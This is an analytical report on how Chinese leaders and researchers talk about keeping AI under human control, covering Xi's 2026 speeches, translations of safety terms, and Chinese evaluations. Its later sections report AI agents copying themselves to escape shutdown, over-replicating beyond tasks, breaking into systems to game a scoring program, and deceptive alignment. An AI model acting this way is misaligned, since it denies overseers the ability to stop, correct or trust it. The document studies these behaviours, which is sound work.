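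The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China's agreement to something Washington wanted is slightly better evidence of seriousness than repeating its own slogan would have been. But China gave up little by agreeing, because neither it nor the United States was known to be planning to hand the decision to a machine, and the understanding included no way to verify compliance. It also hasn't clearly led to anything broader. In November 2026 the US treasury secretary claimed there was a wider agreement on military decisions, but Xinhua's accounts don't support that.

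### Shanghai, July 2026

Premier Li Qiang (not the law professor of the same name who wrote the glossary entry on loss of control) opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He argued that humanity should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), but the government didn't publish his full remarks. Xi attended in person a year later, and the full text of his remarks appeared the same day.

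In the second of his four points in *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, Xi (2026) called for AI to be a trusted tool for humanity (人类的可信工具). He then asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to prevent misuse (防范滥用恶用) and keep AI under human control. At the Politburo session of April 2025, he had asked for much the same measures, but only to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable", without specifying who should control it.

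Most of this would suit a campaign against fraud or deepfakes. The only danger Xi names in the sentence is misuse, which requires a human culprit. However, he also refers to "inherent" and "secondary" risks (内生和衍生风险). In a DigiChina forum on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies takes "inherent" as a possible sign that he worries about flaws in the models themselves. Her reading is reasonable, but yansheng (衍生), translated as "secondary" in the English speech, is also the word for Framework 2.0's "derivative" risks, which include AI escaping human control. If Xi's speechwriters were following the framework, loss of control would come under "secondary" risks rather than "inherent" ones.

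Xi mentions loss of control near the end, well away from the formula. In the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), AI is "advancing at a staggering speed" and governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese connects the two more closely, with a "the more..., the more..." construction (越……越……): the faster AI develops, the more promptly people must improve their measures against shikong (防范失控的措施越要及时完善). In this wording the danger grows with the technology, which fits AI that becomes harder to manage as it becomes more capable. It also fits an industry that moves faster than its regulators, since Xi doesn't specify what would be out of control.

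Arcesati believes this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. Xi had used similar language about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January 2026.

Press coverage could make Xi seem more explicit than he was. *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026), in Thailand's The Nation, reports that he wanted to prevent "autonomous systems from operating beyond meaningful human control". The Chinese text mentions neither autonomous systems nor "meaningful" control, a term from debates about autonomous weapons. The article also reports that Xi compared AI to a powerful horse that needs a rider to control its direction. In the speech, Xi mentions a horse that should run both fast and steadily, but he doesn't mention a rider.

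### Washington, September 2026

Xi returned to the subject twice on 24 September, first in his arrival remarks at the White House and then in talks with Trump. Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) uses "human control" for both, but the Chinese wording differs, and neither version contains the formula from July.

| Occasion | Chinese | Closer translation | Xinhua's English |
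|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 发展好、管控好人工智能 | develop AI well and manage it well | "develop and manage AI for good" |
| Arrival | 人工智能发展始终受控于人 | AI's development is always controlled by people | "the development of AI is always under human control" |
| Talks | 保持人类对人工智能技术的管控 | keep humanity's management and control of AI technology | "maintain human control over AI technologies" |

The word in the first and third rows is guankong (管控), which combines "manage" and "control". Xinhua translates it as "manage" in one place and "control" in the other. Officials use it for measures such as epidemic restrictions, and Framework 2.0 uses it for the existing controls on weapons knowledge. It suggests administrative measures, such as permits, inspections and limits on who may do what, more than an engineer's ability to interrupt a program.

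In July Xi wanted AI under human control, but in the second row he wants its development under human control, which could mean the pace and direction of a whole industry. The phrase continues 造福于民 ("benefiting the people"), so Xi probably chose the wording partly for its rhythm. The wording is also one character away from 受制于人 ("at the mercy of others"), a common complaint about China's dependence on foreign technology. The context makes clear that he didn't mean that, but a careless translation or keyword search might mix them up.

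In the Chinese text of his arrival remarks, Xi devotes one sentence to AI and names no danger. The sentence comes between a request for fair treatment of Chinese companies and an offer to cooperate against drugs. Xinhua's Chinese readout of the talks puts the line about guankong right after a call for the two countries to work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The line has no subject in Chinese, but Xinhua's English version adds "the two sides", which makes it sound more like a joint undertaking.

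Neither Chinese text contains shikong (loss of control). Xi had raised loss of control before a worldwide audience two months earlier, but he apparently left it out when he spoke to the president of the United States, the other country that could do most about it. He may have raised it in private, since readouts are selective, but the public record from Washington is milder than the one from Shanghai.

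### How much of it is worry?

The main evidence that Xi is worried about autonomous AI comes from the July speech. He asked how people should live with machines once machines begin to think (当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处), and he warned of shikong without tying it to misuse. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, writes in the same DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of a speech or mention it in passing, but now give it a prominent place. Lu thinks Beijing saw little urgency while Chinese models lagged behind, and began to take safety more seriously as the models approached the frontier.

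People with such worries also had access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, said publicly that July that AI in charge of its own training could exceed "the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has long warned about such outcomes, met a Politburo member and a vice-minister of science on the same trip to Shanghai. According to an official account of his meeting with the vice-minister, Hinton said that AI "must remain under human control", so the phrase also fairly summarizes what alarmed scientists had been telling Chinese officials. However, nobody has published what Zheng told the Politburo, and he may have given his warning only at the July conference.

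The Party's documents suggest a more general worry. Its most important meeting of 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, and Concordia AI notes that the meeting grouped the subject with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. According to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Xi co-edited the official study materials on that meeting, which call for forward-looking prevention and for reducing the risks as far as possible. Leaders might plan for dangers that haven't appeared yet because they take runaway AI seriously, or because they are worried about new kinds of cybercrime.

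Arcesati isn't convinced that the leadership shares the concerns of foreign safety researchers. One reason is an essay that the Party's leading theory journal published the day before Xi's speech. Arcesati reads it as pointing towards a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment, subjectivity and power in an age of AI. On that view, people could lose control by letting a machine think for them, even if it did exactly as they asked. This serious concern is closer to the 2021 norms than to worries about an AI that resists shutdown.

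### A phrase nobody has to pay for

A sceptic could answer that leaders repeat the formula because no government favours AI outside human control, so the phrase offends nobody and commits China to nothing in particular. Trump's post on the day of the September talks supports this argument. He wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’*. If Trump could hear Xi's call for human control and still believe that Xi wanted no change, the call can't have sounded very demanding. But this is only Trump's description, and the Chinese readout doesn't contain it. It also conflicts with Xi's request in July for new laws and emergency systems.

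Xi's position on open-source models is better evidence of what he means by control. In the first of his four points in Shanghai, he encouraged countries to share AI openly (鼓励开源开放), and in the second he said AI should always be under human control. These aims conflict once a model is dangerous enough, because developers can't recall downloaded copies. Xi didn't mention the conflict. A leader who was mainly worried about runaway AI would probably have set some conditions on open sharing.

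Lu describes the existing requirements on the underlying models as modest, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. By the end of October 2026 China had new AI export controls, although Concordia AI wrote in a headline that they didn't mean the end of open models. The controls don't show what Chinese leaders fear. As Arcesati pointed out in July, when the controls were only a rumour, restricting access to Chinese models could reflect fear of what the models might do or fear that foreigners would get hold of Chinese know-how.

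### Whose control?

The tools Xi lists for keeping AI under "human" control are laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency powers. These belong to governments, so in practice Chinese officials would do much of the controlling. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, heard speakers at the conference's smaller sessions discuss whether humanoid robots should have ID numbers from factory to scrapyard, so that someone could monitor and assess them in real time. This would be a form of control over robots, but it could also give the authorities a lot of information about the people who own them.

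HRIC (2026), a report from the campaign group Human Rights in China, takes the political reading further. It describes China's new international AI body as part of the global expansion of an "AI control model", and points out that Chinese AI models still reflect political and ideological restrictions. Xi's third point in Shanghai gives this some support. He wanted to shape AI's values with humanity's common values (全人类共同价值), one of his own diplomatic slogans. He presented this as a defence of cultural diversity, but someone has to decide which values are common, and Beijing would like a large part in that decision.

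This reading has a weakness as an explanation of the formula's wording. Chinese leaders openly say that the Party should lead something when they mean it, and they have set phrases for it. Renlei (人类) means the human species, which is a strange word to choose if the real subject is the Party's authority. More likely, Xi sees no gap between human control and Party control. On that view, the state acts for the people, so an AI that obeys the state is under human control.

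This also means that the formula doesn't specify whom an AI should obey when humans disagree. If a censor wants a chatbot to stay silent and a user wants an answer, the chatbot is under human control whichever of them it obeys.

### A claim to lead

Xi spoke in Shanghai on the day China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in the city and has 29 founding members. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Semafor covered the speech under the headline *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026). Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) likewise treats the conference as a way for China to promote its ideas about governing AI, especially to poorer countries.

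The formula's position in the speech fits this. Immediately after it, Xi asked countries to oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He didn't name the United States, but Chinese officials usually complain about American export controls in these terms. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) puts human control and this complaint into one sentence and leaves out the laws, the monitoring and the misuse, so human control is little more than an introduction to the complaint.

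But China can bid for leadership without the formula. Thome explains the whole conference without mentioning human control, because the training places, the new organisation and the open models are enough to attract support. The theory also works less well for Xi's remarks in Washington. There he said nothing about the new organisation or developing countries, and described China and the United States as the two major AI countries with a responsibility to manage the technology. He was claiming equal rank with one rival rather than speaking for the rest of the world.

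These explanations can all be partly right. The wish to lead explains why Xi chose that forum, and the habits of the Chinese state explain the tools he proposed. Neither does much to explain the sentence about shikong, since he could have offered training places and attacked export controls without it. The simplest explanation for that sentence is that he had some real worry. It is much harder to tell how large a disaster he feared, though the open-source promise suggests he didn't think it was close.

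### The same words, five years apart

The formula is identical in 2021 and July 2026, so its wording has not become more specific, but it has become more prominent. In 2021 it came from a committee of experts, while in 2025 and 2026 the premier and then Xi used it or something like it at the country's biggest AI event.

The text around the phrase has become more specific about some things and less about others. The 2021 norms don't describe any danger in the passage on control, whereas Xi named misuse and, later in the speech, loss of control. He also listed the kinds of institution he wanted. But the norms come close to giving a test, which is whether a person can refuse the system, leave it, and stop it at any time. The 2026 speech has no equivalent, and the Washington remarks are vaguer still.

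The test would be useful against the danger that Xi added. An agent that blocked its own off switch would clearly violate the 2021 norms, because someone would have tried to stop it and failed. Whether it violated the 2026 version would depend on what "control" means, which Xi didn't explain. An engineer could start following the norms by building a reliable off switch, but would learn from the speech mainly to expect new laws and more monitoring.

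## What words do Chinese researchers use for self-replication, deception and power-seeking?

Researchers who test whether an AI is under human control look for behaviours such as self-replication, deception and power-seeking. Chinese researchers have mostly taken their list of these behaviours from English-language safety research, and they publish much of their own work in English. Their Chinese terms are usually calques, translations that copy a foreign term part by part. Several are less precise than the English originals because Chinese readers already know the words from crime reports, politics or science fiction.

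| English source term | Chinese | Variants | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | 自我复制 (ziwo fuzhi) | None of note | Doesn't specify who decided on the copying |
| Deception | 欺骗 (qipian) | "Strategic deception and scheming", in English | Also swindling a person, or fooling a machine |
| Deceptive alignment | 欺骗性对齐 (qipianxing duiqi) | 背叛转折 ("treacherous turn"), a related idea | Aligned with whose goals or values? |
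| Power-seeking | 寻求权力 (xunqiu quanli) | 寻求外部权力 ("seek external power"); "resource acquisition", in English | Suggests political authority |
| Self-awareness | 自我意识 (ziwo yishi) | 自主意识 ("autonomous consciousness"); "self-perception", in English | Accurate self-knowledge, or a conscious mind |
| Recursive self-improvement | 递归自我改进 (digui ziwo gaijin) | 遞迴式自我改進; 自我提升; 自我迭代进化 | AI that helps engineers, or AI that replaces them |

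The second column gives the literal translation for deceptive alignment and power-seeking. The Chinese variants come from Framework 2.0, scholars, Alibaba's chief executive, and newspapers in Singapore and the United States.

### Copying and improving

Ziwo fuzhi (自我复制, "self-replication") is the clearest of these translations. Biologists use it for DNA and security engineers for computer viruses, so a Chinese reader will correctly picture something that makes copies of itself. Framework 2.0 also uses this term. But the "self" (自我, ziwo) only specifies what the system copies, so the term covers both a program that copies itself on its owner's orders and one that does so to survive a shutdown. This ambiguity causes problems in the experiments.

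Digui (递归, "recursive") is a word from mathematics and programming for a procedure that calls itself. It is precise, but many newspaper readers won't know it. *AI发展再不踩刹车 恐毁灭人类世界？*, a September 2026 commentary in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao, explains recursive self-improvement as AI's ability to build the next, more powerful generation of AI. This definition doesn't require progress to speed up. *前Anthropic吹哨者：AI失控機率「高於一半」*, from the US Chinese-language newspaper World Journal, describes existing models that help to develop better ones, faster and faster, which means engineers could still be doing most of the work.

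Lianhe Zaobao's *专家：若不加强安全保障 先进AI可能带来致命后果* uses ziwo tisheng (自我提升), which outside AI describes people improving themselves, for example by taking evening classes. Eddie Wu of Alibaba used a fourth phrase, about AI that iterates and evolves by itself. These variants differ more in tone than in meaning. The newspapers were reporting an American debate, so their wording is weak evidence of which phrase a laboratory in Beijing would choose.

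Translation can also change how far along the process seems to be. According to the commentary in Lianhe Zaobao, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI has already entered the stage (已进入……阶段) of recursive self-improvement. In his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that this "is starting to happen across the industry".

Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, was the best-placed Chinese scientist to raise the subject. That July he devoted one slide of a keynote at the World AI Conference to safety and governance. According to Concordia AI, Zheng argued that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself, and that it would develop faster, perhaps beyond human control, once it ran its own training. He also warned that rushing AI into use might give a company or country a temporary advantage but make systems harder to explain and oversee.

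Concordia describes this as a warning about recursive self-improvement. Its account is in English, so it is unclear whether Zheng said digui or something looser, but the label fits because he described the essential part of the idea, AI that speeds up its own development. The warning was a small part of a talk about systems that understand goals and make plans. It still carries some weight, because Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before and had no obvious reason to start unless he thought it mattered.

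### Who deceives whom

Qipian is the everyday Chinese word for deceiving someone, including cheating them out of money. The crime of fraud is called zhapian (诈骗), but an article about scams can easily contain both words. In computer security, qipian is also the usual translation of "spoofing", in which an attacker's machine poses as a trusted one. An AI text that mentions qipian could therefore be about a criminal who uses a cloned voice to rob a pensioner, an attacker who fools a face scanner, or a model that misleads its developers. Only the last is directly relevant to loss of control, because in the other two cases a person does the deceiving.

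Even when the AI does the deceiving, its target may be a program. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for ways to "deceive or alter the scoring program" (欺骗或修改评分程序) in a test. A scoring program can't hold false beliefs, and English-speaking researchers would more often call this gaming the test or "reward hacking". The behaviour is worrying, but a model can game a test without hiding anything from people.

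In English, the Shanghai AI Lab uses the term "strategic deception and scheming", which excludes scams and spoofing. In its February 2026 update, the lab found that this risk was highly sensitive to how truthful the data was, and that contaminating only 1–5% of the data was enough to affect it. The word "strategic" may therefore not always fit, since a model that picked up dishonest habits from bad data might not be pursuing any strategy.

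The Shanghai Consensus, a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists signed in July 2025, warns of growing evidence that future AI systems "may deceive humans and escape our control", according to Concordia AI. Andrew Yao and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, were among those who signed it.

Deceptive alignment is a narrower idea, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training because it has worked out that this will stop them from changing its goals. The behaviour looks the same as real obedience until the model has a chance to act differently. Liu and colleagues use "treacherous turn" for the moment when the model takes that chance.

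The Chinese word for "alignment", duiqi (对齐), literally means lining things up, and writers usually specify what should line up with what. Beijing's 2023 measures refer to human intentions, Framework 2.0 to values, and the Lianhe Zaobao article on the Hugging Face attack to goals (目标对齐). In that article, alignment means getting an AI to finish a job while respecting the obvious unstated conditions, such as not deleting files.

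The choice of words affects what readers take "deceptive alignment" to mean. Suppose a Chinese chatbot has information about a banned subject but tells a user that it doesn't. This isn't deceptive alignment, because its developers wanted it to behave that way. But a reader who knows only the ordinary meanings of the two Chinese words could reasonably think it was, since the chatbot is aligned with official values and is deceiving someone.

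### Power without politics

In English-language safety research, "power" is anything that helps an AI achieve almost any goal, including money, computing resources, passwords and influence over people. No single Chinese word covers that range. Quanli (权力) is the literal translation, but it makes readers think of officials. It is also pronounced the same as quanli (权利), which means "rights", so a listener could mistake "power-seeking" for "rights-seeking".

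Framework 2.0 avoids part of the problem, perhaps by accident, because it lists acquiring resources and pursuing quanli separately. An English-speaking researcher would probably count both as power-seeking. Someone who searched Chinese texts only for quanli would miss resource acquisition, which engineers can observe more easily.

Researchers who want to measure power-seeking also do better with narrower terms. Shi and Xiong (2025), of Tianjin University, built *CRiskEval*, a Chinese dataset that divides frontier risks into seven types, including "resource acquisition" and "malicious coordination". It grades the risk on four safety levels, up to "extremely hazardous". *CRiskEval* measures a model's inclinations, which are closer to what "seeking" means than the skills that many other tests measure. However, the answers only show what a model will write, and a model that gives sensible answers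 might still act differently if it had access to a bank account.

### Skynet and the examination hall

Newspaper readers who see ziwo yishi ("self-awareness") in Framework 2.0 will probably think of consciousness rather than a model's accurate knowledge about itself. In the plot summary of *The Terminator* in the first of the Lianhe Zaobao commentaries, the computer Skynet awakens and develops self-awareness (觉醒并产生自我意识), then starts a nuclear war. Framework 2.0 contains the same two phrases.

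Researchers usually avoid the film's meaning when they write in English. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues credit the systems they tested with "self-perception" and "situational awareness", which are practical abilities such as knowing which files to copy or recognising a test.

"Situational awareness" is hard to translate into Chinese. The established translation, taishi ganzhi (态势感知), is a military and cybersecurity term for monitoring a battlefield or a network, so readers might think it describes a surveillance system rather than an AI that recognises a test. This may be partly why some technical documents still use ziwo yishi (自我意识, "self-awareness").

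### Eleven systems out of 32

Pan and his colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai have made the strongest Chinese claims about self-replication. In a 2024 paper, they reported that two AI systems, based on models from Meta and Alibaba, had crossed the "red line" of self-replication. They warned that uncontrolled copying could lead AIs to form a species and collude against people.

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 AI systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* and reported that 11 could replicate themselves. They count a copy only if it runs separately from the original and has the same functions, so installing a different model doesn't qualify. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% of attempts with 14 billion parameters to 70% with 123 billion. Each system had ten attempts, so it apparently needed only one success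 to be counted among the 11.

The definition is less strict about the circumstances of the copying. "No human intervention" in the title means that nobody helped during the process, but the researchers had told the systems to copy themselves and supplied a target device within their reach. Their summary says that systems found ways to survive a shutdown command, but in that scenario the researchers had instructed them to avoid termination. In a separate, more troubling scenario, some systems copied themselves out of their original device without explicit instructions, after detecting signs during another task that people meant to shut them down.

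Pan and colleagues mostly tested open models, which anyone can download, because a copy of a closed model would still depend on the company's servers. This choice is sensible, but the results are weak evidence of how easily a closed model could steal its own files. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Success increased with ability, so later models would presumably do better.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had judged the risk from their own models to be minimal. Pan and colleagues say their findings contradict this, and that they followed the same evaluation protocol. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as replication. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the best models of late 2025 were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them.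 Pan and colleagues' definition doesn't require a copy to keep access to its machine once somebody tries to remove it. AISI adds that even a perfect score on its test wouldn't prove that a model could replicate in practice, or that it would try to without being asked.

### Copies that nobody needed

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai AI Lab tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. They gave the agents ordinary jobs in which extra copies could be useful, such as keeping an online service fast under heavy use. Over half of the 21 models showed a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled" self-replication.

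That figure depends heavily on how "uncontrolled" is defined. In the test on busy services, Zhang and colleagues counted a run against an agent only if it made more copies than the task required. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies over ten runs and never exceeded the limit, while Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B made 66 and exceeded it every time. Both succeeded in copying themselves in every run, so they would have looked equally dangerous in a test that measured only success. This is a good objection to Pan and colleagues' method, and Zhang and colleagues make it forcefully.

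Zhang and colleagues define self-replication as an agent copying its entire self onto other machines without human supervision, but in their busy-service test the agent added copies of its own service to a group of computers it already had permission to manage. A company that ended up with six copies instead of two would have a larger bill and could delete the extras. This is probably loss of control by the law professor Li Qiang's definition, since the agent did more than anyone intended, but it is much less serious than the escape described in Framework 2.0.

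Some of the detailed results are less frightening than the headline figure. Models that reasoned before acting were less likely to make too many copies. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 did so in 80% of runs with reasoning and 100% without it. In the busy-service test, the researchers also threatened four models with shutdown. None exceeded the limit more often than before, and the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 60% of runs to 20%. However, Zhang and colleagues report that pressure to survive can lead to aggressive copying, so the effect may depend on how the threat relates to the task. Each model had only ten runs per test, so small differences mean little.

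### What CAICT will certify

CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, added a frontier safety category to its government-backed AI Safety Benchmark in version 2.0, released on 10 February 2026. According to AI Safety in China, the category covers model self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. The original 2024 benchmark covered content, resistance to attack and applications. Version 2.0 also adds tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance.

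The list mixes a trait (self-awareness), a behaviour (deception), an outcome that could result from either (loss of control), and misuse, which depends on a person. If a model scored badly only on self-awareness, that wouldn't obviously be a concern unless the tests showed that it used what it knows about itself to mislead people.

CAICT's test list includes self-awareness, so its testers have to decide what would count as evidence of it. They presumably mean something they can check, such as whether a model can detect that it is being tested, though they could also ask the model whether it has feelings.

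The new category's importance depends on whether CAICT uses it. The results CAICT published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, less than CAICT had promised in the 2024 version. The first results of 2026 covered agents on phones and other devices. Harmful content was rare, but many agents did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of Benchmark 2.0, and AI Safety in China could not say when the full set of frontier risks would be tested.

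Participation also seems to be voluntary. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT invited companies to register their models for a first round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results. Companies might be more interested in a certificate for secure coding than in one showing that a model doesn't deceive its developers.

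### An index of loss of control

Concordia AI, the Beijing-based safety organisation that helped write Shanghai's risk framework, publishes more regular figures. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that the highest loss-of-control index had risen by 50% in a year. The increases were 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks.

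Concordia scores models for what they can do and how safely they behave, so this index can rise when a model becomes more capable without becoming safer. A 50% rise doesn't mean that people lost control of AI 50% more often. Honesty is one of the main measures. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 points on an honesty test, and 30% scored below 50.

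That is reasonable, but honesty is only loosely related to loss of control. A model that flatters its users or invents an excuse would score badly even if it were no more likely to resist a shutdown, and a perfectly honest model could announce that it was about to delete a database and then do it. Concordia's index is probably more useful for comparing models than for estimating how close anyone is to losing control of one.

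The 2026 findings are more pessimistic. On 29 May, Concordia AI said in a summary of its first-quarter report that risk trends were "splitting apart", with safeguards against misuse improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. This suggests that developers were getting better at making models refuse dangerous requests, but not at preventing harmful behaviour that starts with the model. In August, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could reflect changes in the tests, because Concordia had launched version 2.0 of the platform only on 19 July. The announcement's headline also didn't single out loss of control.

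### The same words, with different thresholds

Chinese researchers use these technical terms more uniformly than officials use the policy terms. Kekong ("controllable") can refer to domestic chips or banned content, whereas ziwo fuzhi ("self-replication") has neither meaning when applied to an AI. The researchers' terms also have English originals that a reader can look up. However, some of this uniformity comes from publishing in English, and it is weaker evidence of how the same people talk to colleagues or officials in Chinese.

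Chinese researchers agree on the word for self-replication but not on when a system has done it. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan announced that AI had crossed the red line for self-replication. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Lab tested newer models for self-replication and other risks and put none in its red zone. The Fudan team tested whether a system could copy itself, while the lab also considers where people would use the system and what might cause harm. Neither group misused the term, but their conclusions seem to contradict each other when read without the methods.

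The *Lianhe Zaobao* article on the Hugging Face attack uses the policy term shikong precisely. A subheading says that a single intrusion doesn't amount to shikong (一次入侵不代表失控). The article follows the *International AI Safety Report* in reserving the word for systems that people could regain control of only with extreme difficulty, if at all. By that standard, neither Pan and colleagues' copies nor Zhang and colleagues' extra servers would count.

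The technical terms vary most where they have entered policy. The clearest example is self-awareness, as the same four characters can refer to a test result at CAICT and a machine's awakening in Framework 2.0. TC260, which released the framework, may now have to reconcile such differences. In March 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Lab, with Wei Kai of CAICT as one of the vice-chairs. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. But the priorities that TC260 published a few days later, as listed by AI Safety in China, were risk grading, security capability assessments, humanlike chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection. The list has no separate standard for self-replication or deception, though a standard on agents could define either term.

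## How often and how consistently do the terms appear?

The 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan. Martin Chorzempa, who gives both figures in DigiChina's forum on the plan, concludes that AI has gone from a "sideshow" to a key part of the government's ambitions. He doesn't say whether he included words such as zhinengti (智能体, "agent"), which contains only half of the Chinese term for AI, or whether he used the Chinese text or a translation. Either choice could change the totals, but the gap is probably too wide for this to matter much. Even if the new plan were twice as long, AI would still come up more than four times as often per page.

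The figures don't show which kind of AI the planners had in mind.

A phrase can also become more prominent because a policy has failed. In the same forum, Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, points out that the 2021 plan had a single call to strengthen the role of companies in innovation, while the new plan has a whole chapter on it. He takes this as a tacit admission that the problem has become worse. Similarly, officials who write "controllable" more often could be either more or less confident that they can control AI.

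### Papers and safety tests

In their 2022 study of Chinese work on general AI, Hannas and colleagues noted a "near absence of data-driven research" on the subject, especially research that used Chinese sources. Their study includes a section on Chinese experts' views and an appendix of indicators and keyword lists. The lists are part of a system for finding relevant people, laboratories and projects. For that purpose, it is presumably better for a list to be too broad than too narrow, so the lists would be a poor basis for counting how often a term has a particular meaning.

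Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) found nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over the previous six months, up from six a month over the seven months before that, or roughly 130 papers in all. It counted only papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and studied large models or AI models for science. Concordia acknowledged that this excluded many relevant papers on smaller models. The count included studies of how well models withstand attacks, such as attempts to get round their safeguards, but excluded work on securing model weights, data and the facilities where companies develop AI. The Chinese term for "AI safety" (人工智能安全) also covers the excluded security work, so a simple search for the term could have produced a very different total.

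Safety papers increased by Concordia AI's rules, but the monthly averages don't show whether safety took up a larger share of Chinese AI research. Research on large models was growing quickly after ChatGPT, and safety papers may just have grown with it. The figures are also out of date, since Concordia AI released a new edition in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* describes technical safety research in China as still growing, even though independent safety groups have almost no money.

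According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted a release only if safety results had been published for that model by name, and ignored general claims that a company had tested or safety-trained its models. Of the 857 releases, 31 qualified, and nine of those had results at or before launch. The rule is clear enough that someone else could repeat the count and check it. But a release could qualify with either a toxicity test or a test of whether the model would escape control, so even a much higher figure would not have shown that companies were testing for catastrophic risks.

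These counts measure mentions of AI, papers and test results. Finding out how often shikong ("loss of control") refers to runaway AI requires reading the passages.

### What a search catches and misses

A simple search of a Chinese text matches the search term wherever its characters appear together, even inside a longer word. A search for kekong (可控, "controllable") also finds 不可控, "uncontrollable". A search for rengong zhineng ("artificial intelligence") also finds every mention of general AI. But a search for chaoji zhineng (超级智能) misses the longer term for superintelligence, 超级人工智能, because it has two extra characters in the middle.

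A count of shikong ("loss of control") includes unrelated compounds such as "thermal runaway", a term from battery engineering, and misses synonyms. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* mentions a commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website that refers to "AI breaking loose". The original Chinese phrase might not contain shikong.

Set phrases can make a count misleading even when the search works perfectly. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01*, an Australian think tank's newsletter, points out that Xi's July speech used a four-character slogan, "open source and openness" (开源开放), that dates from the 2017 AI plan and seems to refer to sharing more broadly. Newspapers took the speech as an endorsement of open-source AI models. A count of "open source" (开源) would record a hit in both the speech and the plan, but it wouldn't show whether Xi had made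 a decision about models or repeated a nine-year-old phrase.

Longer documents tend to contain more hits. SESEC found that Framework 2.0 kept the structure of 1.0 but added detail in each section, so more mentions of a term in 2.0 need not mean that the drafters gave it more weight. Counting hits per 10,000 characters, for example, helps adjust for length but not for genre. An AI safety framework is meant to list hazards, so it is likely to mention them more often than a five-year plan, which mostly lists things to build, even if the drafters of both are equally worried.

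### An invented search for shikong

In an invented example, a researcher searches a collection of Chinese policy texts for shikong and gets 120 hits. She reads them all and finds that 30 concern AI escaping human control, while the rest are about other topics, such as batteries, traffic and epidemics. Precision is the share of hits that are relevant, so here it is 30 out of 120, or 25%.

She then reads the rest of the collection and finds 20 more passages that describe AI escaping control in different words. Recall is the share of relevant passages that the search found. The search found 30 of the 50, so recall is 60%.

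Her search returned 120 hits, more than twice the actual number of relevant passages (50), yet it missed two-fifths of those passages. She could improve the search by excluding the phrases for battery failures and car accidents. If that removed 60 irrelevant hits, precision would rise to 50% and recall would stay at 60%. If she searched only for "escape from human control" (脱离人类控制), nearly every hit might be relevant, but she would probably miss most of the relevant passages.

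Precision is fairly easy to check because one only has to read the hits. Checking recall requires reading texts the search didn't find, or at least a random sample of them.

### When two readers disagree

Readers may also disagree about which passages are relevant. Suppose two coders independently sort the same 120 passages into "escape" and "other", and agree on 102 of them, or 85%. If each coder puts about 28% of the passages under "escape", we would expect them to agree on about 60% by chance alone (0.28 × 0.28 for "escape" plus 0.72 × 0.72 for "other").

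A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

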